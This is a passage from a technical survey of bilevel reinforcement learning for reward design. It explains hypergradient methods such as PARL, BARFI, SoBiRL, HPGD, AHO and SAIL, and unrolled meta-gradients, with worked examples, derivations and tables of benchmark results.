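where the sum covers every action in both segments. The first term is the gradient of ordinary preference learning. The second, which PARL adds, measures how the new reward changes the chance of seeing each pair. PARL gets $d\theta^*/dx$ from the implicit function theorem and, according to Prakash and colleagues, uses conjugate gradient for the linear solve.

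The extra term can reverse the direction of the update. Suppose that the reward model in the three-action example is $r_x$ itself, with the penalty as its only parameter. People compare two actions drawn from the softmax agent and prefer the one with the higher value to the designer, choosing at random if the two actions are the same. At $x=0$ and $\tau=0.25$, the first term is −0.057 because about a fifth of the pairs compare the shortcut with the variant, people prefer the shortcut, and a lower penalty predicts this preference better. The second term is +0.073 because three quarters of the pairs contain the shortcut twice, so their labels are random, and a higher penalty makes such pairs rarer. The sum is +0.017, so the full gradient raises the penalty here, whereas ordinary preference learning lowers it.

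Raising the penalty is a mistake for the designer because it sends this agent to the variant. The full gradient is correct for its objective, but that objective measures only how well labels are predicted. Whether the added term helps therefore depends on the task.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested PARL on simulated robots from the DeepMind Control Suite and Meta-World, two standard collections of control tasks, and report that it needed up to 63% fewer samples than existing preference-learning methods. Shen and colleagues, whose penalty method competes with PARL, also credit the corrected objective with a strong gain in performance. The theoretical support is weaker. PARL is proven to converge in a number of outer updates proportional to $1/\epsilon$, but the proof assumes that the agent's problem has a unique solution, which is generally not true for neural-network policies.

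*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) uses the same derivative with the roles exchanged. The policy is the leader and the reward model is the follower, because the policy's behaviour becomes the data for the next reward model. Differentiating the fitted reward model with respect to the policy's weights yields a "steering" term, which describes how the policy's present behaviour will change the reward it later receives. Standard policy updates leave this term out. Computing it requires inverting the Hessian of the reward model's fitting loss. This loss is convex if the reward is linear in its parameters and uses the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the linear solve better justified than PARL's.

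### Blending a reward with a doubtful heuristic

PARL learns a reward from people's judgements. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, start with two rewards that a designer has already written. The primary reward $r_p$ states the goal but is usually sparse, such as 1 for reaching a target and 0 otherwise. The auxiliary reward $r_{\text{aux}}$ is a hint that may or may not be any good. Their system, BARFI, learns a mixture:

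$$r_x(s,a)=x_1(s,a)+x_2(s)\,r_p(s,a)+x_3(s)\,r_{\text{aux}}(s,a).$$

The agent trains on $r_x$, and the outer objective is the agent's return under $r_p$ alone. Like the weights of Hu and colleagues, $x_3$ can cancel or reverse a harmful hint.

The classical way to add a hint safely is potential-based shaping, which Gupta and colleagues argue against at length. Eric Wiewiora had already proved that, for a Q-learning agent, this shaping is equivalent to starting from different initial value estimates. Gupta and colleagues add that it leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged and can make the gradient estimate noisier. With potential $\Phi$, the shaping terms from time $t$ onward telescope to $-\Phi(s_t)$, which doesn't depend on the action and so contributes zero to the gradient on average. Suppose every action in a one-step task earns 1 and the designer, too optimistic, sets $\Phi=3$.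 The agent's update is then scaled by −2 instead of 1, so its mean is still zero but its variance is four times as large.

BARFI also learns the agent's discount factor, and its outer objective charges for a high one. The charge favours rewards that make good actions pay off quickly, because a short-sighted agent can learn from those. Without it, ignoring the hint altogether would often count as an equally good solution. The algorithm runs as follows:

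1. Collect a number of episodes, 150 in some of the tests, and train the policy on them with the simple sum $r_p+r_{\text{aux}}$.
2. Collect three new episodes and use them to estimate the gradient of the primary return with respect to the policy's weights.
3. Multiply this gradient by an approximate inverse Hessian and then by the mixed derivative, both computed from the stored episodes.
4. Update the reward parameters and the discount factor, and add the new episodes to the store.
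5. Take 15 training steps on stored episodes, starting from the previous policy, and return to step 2.

Training on stored episodes makes the calculation much easier than it is in reinforcement learning generally. The inner objective weights the log-probability of each recorded action by the sum of the rewards that followed it. Because the data stay fixed while the policy's parameters change, the Hessian is a plain average of second derivatives. For the linear softmax policies in the smaller tests, the inner objective is concave as long as these sums are positive.

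The resulting agent is not an exact best response, however. If the store held the three actions equally often at $x=0$, the fitted policy would take them in proportion to their rewards of 1, 2 and 1.5, so it would choose the shortcut only 44% of the time. Repeated rounds favour the better actions more strongly as new episodes come in. BARFI in effect differentiates the response of its own training rule, so its rewards can also compensate for flaws in that rule.

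The approximate inverse is crude. In most of the tests it was a Neumann series with six terms and $\eta=0.0005$. For any curvature up to 100, this series multiplies by a factor between 0.0026 and 0.003, whereas the exact inverse would multiply by 1 for a curvature of 1 and by 0.01 for a curvature of 100. Unless the curvatures were well into the hundreds, BARFI was nearly treating the Hessian as a multiple of the identity matrix. This may matter less than it seems, because Prakash and colleagues mention a 2020 study of hyperparameters by Jonathan Lorraine, Paul Vicol and David Duvenaud in which the identity matrix did as well as conjugate gradient. But the three-action example shows that the hypergradient's sign can be wrong, so BARFI's good results don't establish that its hypergradients were accurate.

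### Tests with misaligned hints

Two of the test tasks were CartPole, where the score is the number of steps a pole stays upright, up to 500, and MountainCar, where an underpowered car receives a reward of 1 for reaching the top of a hill. In CartPole, the helpful hint gave the agent +5 for agreeing with a hand-tuned controller and −1 for disagreeing. The misaligned hint was the negative of this. In MountainCar, one hint rewarded pushing in the direction of motion, which is a good strategy, and the other rewarded speed, which is only loosely related to success. The alternatives to BARFI were adding the hint to the primary reward and using it as a potential.

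| Method | CartPole, helpful hint | CartPole, misaligned hint | MountainCar, helpful hint | MountainCar, speed hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARFI | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Simple sum | 498.9 | 9.0 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Potential-based shaping | 9.0 | 500.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

BARFI is the only method that does well throughout. Its protection costs little, about 12 steps in CartPole when the hint is good.

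With potential-based shaping, the agent scored perfectly with the harmful hint and failed with the helpful one, the opposite of what one would expect. The CartPole hints depend on the action, which the theory of potential-based shaping doesn't allow, and Gupta and colleagues extended the formula to cover them. In the extended formula, the telescoping sum subtracts $r_{\text{aux}}(s,a)$ from the value of taking $a$, so a hint that rewards an action discourages it. With the helpful hint, agreeing with the controller was therefore worth 6 less than it would otherwise have been relative to disagreeing, a larger difference than a single wrong push usually makes. The misaligned hint was already reversed, so subtracting it encouraged the right actions. These results are evidence against extending the method to actions, not against potential-based shaping as originally defined. The speed hint is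 a fairer test because speed is part of the state, so shaping preserves the original task. The agent probably failed with that hint because it almost never reached the hilltop to begin with.

A grid-world experiment shows how a well-meant hint can mislead an agent. The agent earned 100 for reaching the far corner and, as a hint, a bonus of 50 for entering the centre, which lies on the way. At a discount factor of 0.99, stepping in and out of the centre forever is worth about 2,500, and an agent trained on the sum of the two rewards learned to circle the centre. BARFI learned a negative weight for the bonus, which turned it into a penalty. In a variant where the hint drew the agent back towards the start in one region and on towards the goal in another, BARFI reversed the hint only in the first region.

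The largest test was HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with a neural-network policy. The primary reward was for forward movement, and the auxiliary reward penalized the use of force. All methods learned to run with the usual penalty, but only BARFI and a version that differentiates through the learning steps made progress when the penalty was four times as large. That version's memory use grew with the number of learning steps, while BARFI's did not. The policy had a single hidden layer of 32 units, so the experiment provides little evidence about large networks. All the experiments, including the search for good settings, used 15 to 16 years of processor time.

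### Learning a reward from correct answers

In a more recent use of the method there are neither preferences nor hints, only examples of correct outputs. Benechehab, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Rewards*, treat a predictive model as an agent that acts once per example. It sees an input, produces an output $\hat y$ and receives a reward that depends on its distance from the correct answer $y$. The outer objective is the log-likelihood of the data under the trained model, and the designer chooses how distance counts:

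$$r_U(\hat y,y)=-(\hat y-y)^\top U\,(\hat y-y).$$

This problem has a known answer when the data are Gaussian with a linear mean, which makes it a good test of the solver. In one dimension, let $u$ be the weight on squared distance and $\tau$ the temperature. If the agent's predictions have the correct mean, it chooses their variance $s^2$ to maximise $-us^2+\tfrac{\tau}{2}\log s^2$, apart from constants, which gives $s^2=\tau/(2u)$. The likelihood is highest when $s^2$ equals the noise variance of the data, $\sigma^2$. The best weight is therefore $u=\tau/(2\sigma^2)$, which is smaller for noisier data. The solver, which used a neural network and conjugate gradient, started from $u=1$ and ended close to this value after 100 outer updates with 50 training steps each.

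They then trained models to predict the next state of HalfCheetah from its current state and action, using three sets of recorded runs. On the first set, the mean squared error was 4.25 with direct training on the likelihood, 1.99 with plain squared distance (no learned weights) and 1.90 with the learned reward. On the outer objective, the negative log-likelihood (lower is better), direct training scored 0.47, the learned reward 2.08 and plain squared distance 5.28. The other two sets gave similar results. The bilevel method therefore improved the reward considerably, but it still did much worse on the outer objective than optimising that objective directly. One likely reason is that a single matrix $U$ applies to every input, whereas a model trained on the likelihood can learn how the noise varies from one state to another.

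## Exact gradients for agents with softmax policies

Implicit differentiation works for any smooth policy, but it needs a linear solve with a Hessian that can be huge, noisy or nearly singular. The designer can skip this solve for a tabular agent with an entropy bonus, because the agent's best response has an explicit form, $\pi^*=\exp\big((Q-V)/\tau\big)$, and the designer only has to differentiate $Q$ and $V$. Yan Yang, Bin Gao and Ya-xiang Yuan show in *Bilevel reinforcement learning via the development of hyper-gradient without lower-level convexity* that these derivatives are themselves value functions, which the designer can estimate by running the trained agent.

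### Differentiating the soft Bellman equation

The softmax probabilities in a state add up to one only if

$$V(s)=\tau\log\sum_a\exp\Big(\frac{r_x(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')}{\tau}\Big).$$

This is the soft Bellman equation. Because $V$ appears on both sides, we need to check that the equation has exactly one solution. The derivative of the right side with respect to $V(s')$ is $\gamma\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)P(s'\mid s,a)$, where $\pi$ is the softmax policy for the current guess at $V$. For each $s$, these derivatives are non-negative and add up to $\gamma$ over all $s'$. So if two guesses differ by at most $d$ in every state, the right sides differ by at most $\gamma d$. Since $\gamma<1$, the right side is a contraction, and applying it repeatedly leads to the same solution from any starting guess.

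Differentiating both sides with respect to $x$ at the solution gives

$$\nabla V(s)=\sum_a\pi^*(a\mid s)\Big[\nabla r_x(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\nabla V(s')\Big].$$

This is a linear system with the matrix $I-\gamma P_{\pi^*}$, where $P_{\pi^*}$ contains the transition probabilities under the agent's policy. Its eigenvalues have absolute values between $1-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$, so it is always invertible, which is not guaranteed for the Hessian of a policy.

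The system is also the ordinary equation for the value of a fixed policy, with $\nabla r_x$ where the reward would normally be. Its solution is therefore an average over runs of the trained agent:

$$\nabla V(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\nabla r_x(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big],\qquad \nabla Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\nabla r_x(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\,a_0=a\Big].$$

Neither formula has a term for the agent's change of policy. This is the envelope theorem again, now applied in every state. Taking the logarithm of the softmax policy and differentiating gives the central result:

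$$\nabla\log\pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac1\tau\big[\nabla Q(s,a)-\nabla V(s)\big].$$

The difference $Q-V$ is the advantage of an action. A change in the reward makes an action more likely if it raises the action's value more than it raises the state's value. The agent reacts more strongly to the change at a lower temperature.

The gradient still involves a matrix inverse, $(I-\gamma P_{\pi^*})^{-1}=\sum_t\gamma^tP_{\pi^*}^t$, but running the agent computes this sum. Cutting the runs off after $T$ steps loses a fraction $\gamma^T$ of the total weight, or about 1% for $\gamma=0.99$ and $T=460$. The error of the truncated Neumann series for the Hessian had no such fixed rate of decay.

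Suppose the outer objective is an average score over one or more runs, $f(x,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{d\sim\pi}[\ell_x(d)]$, as it is in preference learning. The hypergradient is then

$$\frac{dF}{dx}=\mathbb{E}_{d\sim\pi^*}\big[\nabla_x\ell_x(d)\big]+\frac1\tau\,\mathbb{E}_{d\sim\pi^*}\Big[\ell_x(d)\sum_{t}\big(\nabla Q(s_t,a_t)-\nabla V(s_t)\big)\Big],$$

where the inner sum covers every action in $d$. PARL's hypergradient has the same two parts but gets the policy's derivative from a Hessian.

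### The slope in the three-action example

At $\tau=0.5$ and $x=0$ the rewards are 1, 2 and 1.5. Only the shortcut's reward depends on the penalty, and its derivative is −1, so $\nabla V$ is minus the probability that the agent takes the shortcut.

| Action | π | ∇Q | ∇Q − ∇V | ∇ log π | Designer's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended action | 0.090 | 0 | 0.665 | 1.330 | 1 |
| Shortcut | 0.665 | −1 | −0.335 | −0.670 | 0 |
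| Unpenalised variant | 0.245 | 0 | 0.665 | 1.330 | −1 |

The outer value is $0.090-0.245=-0.155$. Multiplying the probability, the derivative of its logarithm and the designer's value in each row, and adding up, gives the hypergradient:

$$\frac{dF}{dx}=\frac{\pi(\text{shortcut})\,\big[\pi(\text{intended})-\pi(\text{variant})\big]}{\tau}=-0.206.$$

A small penalty raises the probabilities of the intended action and the variant by the same percentage. The agent takes the variant almost three times as often as the intended action, so the designer loses more than they gain and should not raise the penalty.

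At $x=2$ and $\tau=0.25$ the formula gives −0.0066, which the Neumann series for the Hessian took about 200 terms to approach. The formula is also less sensitive to sampling noise than the difference between two trained agents. At $x=0$ and $\tau=0.25$, a designer who already has $\nabla V$ can estimate the slope to within 10% from about 1,200 sampled actions. The two-agent estimate at $\lambda=10$ needed about 27,500 independent samples from each agent for the same precision, and it was biased.

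### Algorithms for known and unknown environments

If the designer knows the transition probabilities, they can solve the linear system directly. Yang and colleagues' model-based algorithm, M-SoBiRL, solves it only approximately. It keeps running estimates of the agent's values and of the system's solution, and improves both by a fixed number of steps each time $x$ changes. Because each change in $x$ is small, the old estimates remain good starting points.

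SoBiRL, the version for unknown environments, repeats three steps:

1. Train the agent on the current reward until its policy is close to the softmax best response, starting from the previous policy.
2. Run the agent and average the discounted reward gradients to estimate $\nabla Q$ and $\nabla V$.
3. Insert them in the hypergradient and move $x$.

The designer can multiply the sampled rewards by the right multipliers, add them up, and use automatic differentiation to differentiate the total in one backward pass. This avoids storing $\nabla V$ for a reward network with many weights.

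A designer may also face many agents, or one agent in varying circumstances. *Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment* (Thoma, Pasztor et al., 2024) models this variation as a random context $\xi$, such as the preferences of one household among many or the weather on a given day. The designer commits to one $x$, the agent best-responds in each context, and the hyper-objective is the average $F(x)=\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[f(x,\pi^*_{x,\xi},\xi)\big]$. Computing its exact gradient would require training an agent for every context before each update of $x$.

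The algorithm, Hyper Policy Gradient Descent (HPGD), draws a single context for each update, samples a state and an action, and estimates the derivative of the advantage from runs of random length. A run that ends with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step reaches step $t$ with probability $\gamma^t$. The undiscounted sum of reward gradients along the run therefore equals the full discounted sum on average, so ending the run introduces no bias. At $\gamma=0.99$, a run lasts about 100 steps on average.

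To use HPGD, the designer has to observe runs from a policy that is close to the best response on average, but doesn't have to know how the agent learned it. Soft value iteration, natural policy gradient and soft Q-learning, a method that learns $Q$ from sampled transitions, all produce policies that are close enough. The designer can also use HPGD to change the environment's transition probabilities. $\nabla Q$ then has an extra term for the change in those probabilities, weighted by the value of the states they lead to. Estimating this term requires knowing how $x$ changes the probabilities.

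A designer who controls the agent's training can estimate the hypergradient with far fewer training steps. With soft Q-learning, reducing the hypergradient's bias to order $2^{-K/2}$ takes on the order of $K2^K$ steps. Thoma and colleagues instead stop training at a random time, usually early, and give the rare long runs more weight so that the estimate has the same expected value. This reduces the expected number of steps to order $K^2$, but the variance of the estimate grows in proportion to $K$. For $K=10$, ignoring constants, training takes 100 steps on average instead of about 10,000.

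### Atari games and simulated robots

Yang and colleagues tested SoBiRL on preference learning in three Atari games and three robots from the MuJoCo physics simulator. A program labelled pairs of 25-step segments by their true scores, starting with 600 pairs and stopping at 3,000. All methods trained the agent with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm with an entropy bonus. The comparison included HPGD, the penalty method PBRL, the 2017 preference-learning method of Christiano and colleagues, and an agent that received the true reward. These are mean scores over five runs:

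| Task | SoBiRL | HPGD | PBRL | Christiano and colleagues | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 8,460 | 7,504 | 6,798 | 6,125 | 9,780 |
| Seaquest | 747 | 728 | 651 | 562 | 891 |
| SpaceInvaders | 596 | 602 | 554 | 484 | 784 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,284 | 3,976 | 4,023 | 3,467 | 5,770 |
| Walker2d | 2,996 | 2,488 | 2,258 | 2,389 | 4,553 |
| Hopper | 2,812 | 2,803 | 2,799 | 2,456 | 2,208 |

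SoBiRL has the best score among the preference methods on every task except SpaceInvaders, though several of its leads are small. It beats HPGD by only nine points on Hopper and by 956 on BeamRider, where SoBiRL's own runs have a spread of 1,989. Its lead on Walker2d is much clearer. Yang and colleagues describe SoBiRL as on a par with the agent that received the true reward, which is generous because SoBiRL beat that agent on Hopper but reached only 66% to 87% of its score on five other tasks.

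These experiments don't test the exact hypergradient, because the implementation keeps only the first step of the advantage's derivative. It replaces $\nabla Q(s,a)-\nabla V(s)$ with $\nabla r_x(s,a)$ minus the average of $\nabla r_x$ over the agent's actions in that state. This is correct when the agent acts once, as in the three-action example. But suppose the detector applies the penalty one step later, when the agent has no choice. The reward when the agent chooses then doesn't depend on $x$, and the later state has only one action to average over, so the shortened formula gives a slope of zero. The true slope at $\tau=0.5$ and $x=0$ is $-0.206\,\gamma$. The implementation also adjusts the temperature during training, while the derivation holds it fixed.

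On BeamRider, SoBiRL's learned reward predicted only around 54% of the preferences correctly, barely better than guessing, whereas the reward model of Christiano and colleagues' method predicted about 85%. Yang and colleagues explain that the term for the agent's response leads SoBiRL to explore rewards that produce a better policy, even if they predict preferences less well. But the outer objective in these experiments is to predict preferences. The low accuracy doesn't prove that SoBiRL optimised this objective badly, because accuracy differs from log-likelihood and each method predicts preferences over pairs from its own agent, but it does make the higher game scores poor evidence that the optimisation succeeded.

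### Steering an agent through four rooms

Thoma and colleagues tested HPGD on a grid of four rooms, where the agent has to reach one of two goals, chosen at random. The designer wants the agent to pass through a marked cell on the way and can place penalties on the grid, totalling up to 0.2, but these reduce the designer's own reward. For one goal, the shortest path already leads through the room with the marked cell, so small penalties are enough. For the other goal, the designer has to block the direct route.

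One of the comparison methods, Adaptive Model Design, calculates the hypergradient exactly. At a temperature of 0.001, and when penalties were weighted least, HPGD reached an outer value of 0.91 and the exact method only 0.58. The exact method used 38% of the penalty budget and abandoned the goal that needed a detour, while HPGD used the whole budget and blocked the direct route. Thoma and colleagues attribute HPGD's success to the noise in its gradient, which can move the search out of a local optimum.

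HPGD was clearly better in only two of the nine combinations of temperature and cost tested, however. The exact method was ahead in five, including all three at the highest temperature, where it scored 1.28, 1.13 and 0.97 against HPGD's 1.17, 1.01 and 0.87. A hypergradient gives the slope at the current reward, and following that slope is not guaranteed to lead to the best reward, whether it is computed exactly or estimated with noise.

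In a second test, the designer sets an income tax and a separate sales tax on each of three goods, for two groups of households with different tastes. HPGD raised social welfare by about 25%. A gradient-free method, which only compares outcomes at nearby tax rates, took longer to reach a similar level. HPGD also learned to tax the most popular good lightly and the least popular one heavily, while the other method taxed them at nearly the same rate.

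### Policies that cannot match the softmax

The derivation assumes that the agent can give every action exactly its softmax probability, which a neural network may be unable to do. In July 2026, Naman Saxena, Mudit Gaur and Vaneet Aggarwal extended the formula to agents with this limitation in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*. Their algorithm, Approximate Hypergradient Optimization (AHO), keeps the softmax formula but evaluates it with the best policy the network can represent. It learns $\nabla Q$ and $\nabla V$ from sampled transitions, just as an agent learns its ordinary values, but with $\nabla r_x$ as the reward.

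Two numbers measure how badly the network falls short. Let $\pi$ be the network's best policy and $\pi^B$ the softmax policy computed from the values of $\pi$. In every state,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big|\log\pi^B(a\mid s)-\log\pi(a\mid s)\big|\le\epsilon_{kl},\qquad \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big\|\nabla_x\log\pi^B(a\mid s)-\nabla_x\log\pi(a\mid s)\big\|\le\epsilon_{fd}.$$

The first number measures how much the two policies differ at the current reward, and the second measures how differently they change with the reward. The hypergradient's error is at most a constant times their sum, and the error is zero if the network can represent every softmax policy.

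The constants in this bound are large. With the paper's experimental settings (pairs of 50-step segments, a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1), the factor multiplying $\epsilon_{fd}$ is about two million. This is a worst case, but the theorem still guarantees little about a particular network unless $\epsilon_{fd}$ is tiny.

The error can reverse the sign of the slope. Suppose that the agent in the three-action example can't tell the shortcut from the variant and has to give both the same probability. At $\tau=0.5$ and $x=0$, its best policy takes the intended action 10% of the time and each of the others 45%. A higher penalty makes the pair less attractive on average, so this agent moves towards the intended action, and the true slope is +0.135. The softmax formula gives −0.314 because it includes a shift from the shortcut to the variant that this agent can't make. The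 error terms, $\epsilon_{kl}=0.46$ and $\epsilon_{fd}=0.94$, are large enough that the theorem doesn't rule out the wrong sign. Implicit differentiation would get the sign right, since it differentiates through the agent's actual weights.

Saxena and colleagues tested AHO on a simulated walker and a simulated cheetah from the DeepMind Control Suite, with 500 labelled pairs and five runs per task. AHO earned more reward than Gaur and Aggarwal's first-order method from 2025. Its outer gradient used a temperature of 100, which divides the term for the agent's response by 100. They left out PARL because, they said, the Hessian of their policy network would have about $7\times10^{12}$ entries. They acknowledge that PARL doesn't need to store the Hessian, but even computing Hessian-vector products would require differentiating through the whole agent, while AHO only differentiates through the much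 smaller reward network.

### When reward and policy determine each other

In the special case that leads to direct preference optimisation (DPO), the designer doesn't need a hypergradient at all. There the agent acts once, as a language model does if its whole answer to a prompt counts as one action, and pays a KL penalty for departing from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If $Z(s)$ is the factor that makes the probabilities of its best response add up to one, then

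$$r(s,a)=\tau\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}+\tau\log Z(s).$$

The unknown $Z(s)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when people compare two of them. Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *SAIL*, substitute this reward into the bilevel problem of preference learning. The inner problem disappears, and what remains is a search over policies for the maximum of

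$$\mathbb{E}_{a_w,a_l\sim\pi}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\tau\log\frac{\pi(a_w\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_w\mid s)}-\tau\log\frac{\pi(a_l\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_l\mid s)}\Big)\Big],\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $a_w$ is the answer that people preferred and $a_l$ the other one. The bracket is DPO's objective. Because the answers come from the policy itself and not from a fixed set, the gradient is DPO's gradient plus a term for the way a change in the policy changes the pairs. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) carries out the same reduction for rankings of any number of answers.

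When the policy still equals the reference, it predicts every comparison with probability one half. All pairs then have the same score, the extra term is zero, and both methods start in the same direction. They can end in quite different places. Suppose a prompt has one good and one bad answer, people always prefer the good one, the reference policy gives each answer half the time, and $\tau=1$. If the policy gives the good answer with probability $p$, it predicts the label of a mixed pair with probability $p$. DPO, trained on mixed pairs, keeps pushing $p$ towards 1. The bilevel objective is

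$$2p(1-p)\log p-\big[1-2p(1-p)\big]\log 2,$$

and it peaks at $p\approx0.77$. Two identical answers give a comparison that nobody can predict, so this objective favours a policy that keeps producing some bad answers for the good ones to beat. Ding and colleagues blame the weaker results of earlier iterative methods on ignoring the extra term, and report that SAIL improved considerably on such methods for little extra computation. In this small case, ignoring it would give the better policy. *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (2026) adds that SAIL came without a formal guarantee of convergence.

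The reduction also works only if the designer can choose any reward. In the three-action example, the designer controls only the penalty, and the variant remains more likely than the intended action at every penalty. Searching over policies directly would lead to a policy that no penalty can produce, as joint gradient ascent did.

With more than one step, the policy no longer determines the reward up to a constant that cancels. The soft Bellman equation gives

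$$r(s,a)=\tau\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}+V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s'),$$

in which $V$ can be any function of the state. This is the freedom of potential-based shaping. Two segments that pass through different states generally have different shaping terms, so their comparison still depends on $V$.

### What the convergence rates measure

The table lists proven results for the penalty and hypergradient methods. The accuracy $\epsilon$ is the largest average squared gradient allowed, and the rates omit constants and logarithmic factors.

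| Method | Agent | Main assumptions | Derivatives | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBRL (Shen and colleagues) | Tabular | Nearly exact training of the reference policy | First | λ/ε outer updates |
| Zeng and colleagues | Tabular | PL condition that weakens with τ; conditions on the Hessian | First | ε⁻³ samples at fixed τ; ε⁻¹⁰ with falling τ |
| Gaur and Aggarwal, 2025 | Continuous states and actions | Uniform PL condition | First | ε⁻³ samples |
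| Gaur and colleagues, 2026 | Neural network, continuous states, finite actions | Strong KL penalty; suitable starting weights; exactly representable values | First | ε⁻² samples |
| PARL | Continuous states and actions | Unique optimum; invertible Hessian | First and second | 1/ε outer updates |
| SoBiRL (Yang and colleagues) | Tabular | Bounded, smooth rewards | First | 1/ε outer updates; with sampling, ε⁻³·⁵ samples |
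| HPGD (Thoma and colleagues) | Tabular | Runs from a nearly optimal policy | First | ε⁻² outer updates |
| AHO (Saxena and colleagues) | Continuous states and actions | PL condition for the agent; isolated optimum | First | ε⁻² samples, down to a fixed error |

The methods can't be ranked by their exponents, because their gradients are of different functions. PBRL uses the gradient of the penalised objective, which matches the bilevel problem only when $\lambda$ is large. Yang and colleagues note that $\lambda$ has to grow at least like $\epsilon^{-1/2}$, which turns PBRL's $\lambda/\epsilon$ into $\epsilon^{-3/2}$ or more. SoBiRL and HPGD follow the agent's unique softmax best response. AHO follows one optimal policy when there may be several, and the method of Gaur and colleagues follows the best policy near the starting weights, which may not be the best overall. The only method whose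 guarantee covers the original agent without an entropy bonus has the worst rate in the table, $\epsilon^{-10}$.

Outer updates also can't be compared directly with samples, because one outer update can require a lot of training. Thoma and colleagues' table implies that HPGD needs on the order of $1/\epsilon$ training steps for each of its $\epsilon^{-2}$ updates if the agent learns by soft Q-learning. (They state the rate as $\delta^{-4}$, where $\delta$ bounds the gradient rather than its square.) Collecting more samples doesn't reduce AHO's error below the level set by $\epsilon_{kl}$, $\epsilon_{fd}$ and the error in the learned values.

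The missing constants can matter more than the exponents. In Yang and colleagues' analysis, the bound on how fast the policy changes with $x$ contains the factor $1/(\tau(1-\gamma))$, which is 1,000 at $\tau=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$. Gaur and colleagues tested their rate on a small problem with two actions. The average squared gradient fell roughly in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of samples, as expected from a rate of $\epsilon^{-2}$. This supports the exponent for their method on that problem, but a designer would have to run the methods on the same task to learn which needs fewer samples for a given accuracy.

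## Differentiating through the agent's learning steps

Unrolling differentiates through the training run itself. Each learning step computes new weights from the current weights and the reward, so the designer can apply the chain rule to the whole sequence of steps. The result, usually called a meta-gradient, is correct for the agent that training produced, even if it has not converged, whereas implicit differentiation and the softmax formulas rely on equations that hold only for a converged policy. Unrolling also does not require a unique best response or an invertible Hessian.

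Differentiating through more learning steps takes more memory and makes the gradient noisier. Most people who use the method therefore differentiate through only a few steps, often just one, but a reward that looks good over a few steps can be poor in the long run.

### From one step to many

Suppose the agent starts with weights $\theta_0$ and takes one gradient step of size $\alpha$. With $B_0$ for the mixed derivative $\nabla^2_{\theta x}J$ at $\theta_0$ and $F_1$ for the designer's value after the step,

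$$\theta_1=\theta_0+\alpha\nabla_\theta J(x,\theta_0),\qquad \frac{d\theta_1}{dx}=\alpha B_0,\qquad \frac{dF_1}{dx}=\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}+\alpha B_0^\top\,\nabla_\theta f(x,\theta_1).$$

There is no Hessian, because the starting weights don't depend on $x$.

In the three-action example, let the agent start from the uniform policy at $x=0$ and take one step of size 1 on the three logits. The average reward is 1.5, so the step lowers the intended action's logit by 1/6, raises the shortcut's by 1/6 and leaves the variant's alone. Raising the penalty would change the three new logits at rates of 1/9, −2/9 and 1/9. After the step, the designer's value has a gradient of 0.294, 0.020 and −0.314 with respect to the logits, so the slope is

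$$\frac{0.294-2\times0.020-0.314}{9}\approx-0.007.$$

The converged slope at $\tau=0.5$ is −0.206. The one-step gradient has the right sign here but is only about a thirtieth as large, because the penalty has little effect on the policy after a single step.

With more steps, a change in $x$ also acts through the weights that earlier steps have already shifted. Let $Z_k=d\theta_k/dx$, and let $H_k$ and $B_k$ be the Hessian and the mixed derivative at step $k$. Differentiating the update gives

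$$Z_{k+1}=(I+\alpha H_k)\,Z_k+\alpha B_k,\qquad Z_0=0,$$

and therefore

$$Z_K=\alpha\sum_{i=0}^{K-1}(I+\alpha H_{K-1})\cdots(I+\alpha H_{i+1})\,B_i .$$

Each $B_i$ is the push that the reward gives at step $i$, and the matrices in front of it carry that push through the remaining steps. For the softmax agent at $\tau=0.5$ and $x=0$, starting from the uniform policy, the recursion gives:

| Learning steps | P(shortcut) | Designer's value | Slope in x |
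|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | −0.051 | −0.007 |
| 2 | 0.44 | −0.078 | −0.032 |
| 5 | 0.55 | −0.105 | −0.110 |
| 10 | 0.62 | −0.116 | −0.172 |
| Converged | 0.67 | −0.155 | −0.206 |

Once the agent has converged, $H$ and $B$ stop changing. Differentiating only the last $n$ steps then gives $\alpha\sum_{i<n}(I+\alpha H)^iB$, which is the truncated Neumann series from implicit differentiation, with the agent's step size as $\eta$. In the example, the last step alone gives a slope of −0.050 and the last five give −0.169. Truncated unrolling therefore also underestimates the response in directions where the return is nearly flat.

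There are two ways to compute the derivative. Reverse mode, the backpropagation used to train neural networks, works backwards from the final policy and handles any number of reward parameters at once, but it has to store or recompute the weights at every step. For a policy with a million weights, storing 10,000 steps takes about 40 gigabytes at 32-bit precision, before counting the intermediate results within each step. Forward mode updates $Z_k$ during training and doesn't need earlier weights, but $Z_k$ has one column for every reward parameter, so this method suits a reward with a couple of parameters but not one represented by a neural network.

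### Later data depend on earlier rewards

The recursion assumes exact gradients, but a real agent estimates each gradient from a batch of episodes $D_k$ collected with its current policy. Changing the reward changes the policy after the first step, which changes the episodes in the next batch and what the agent learns from them. Differentiating the updates with the batches held fixed misses this effect.

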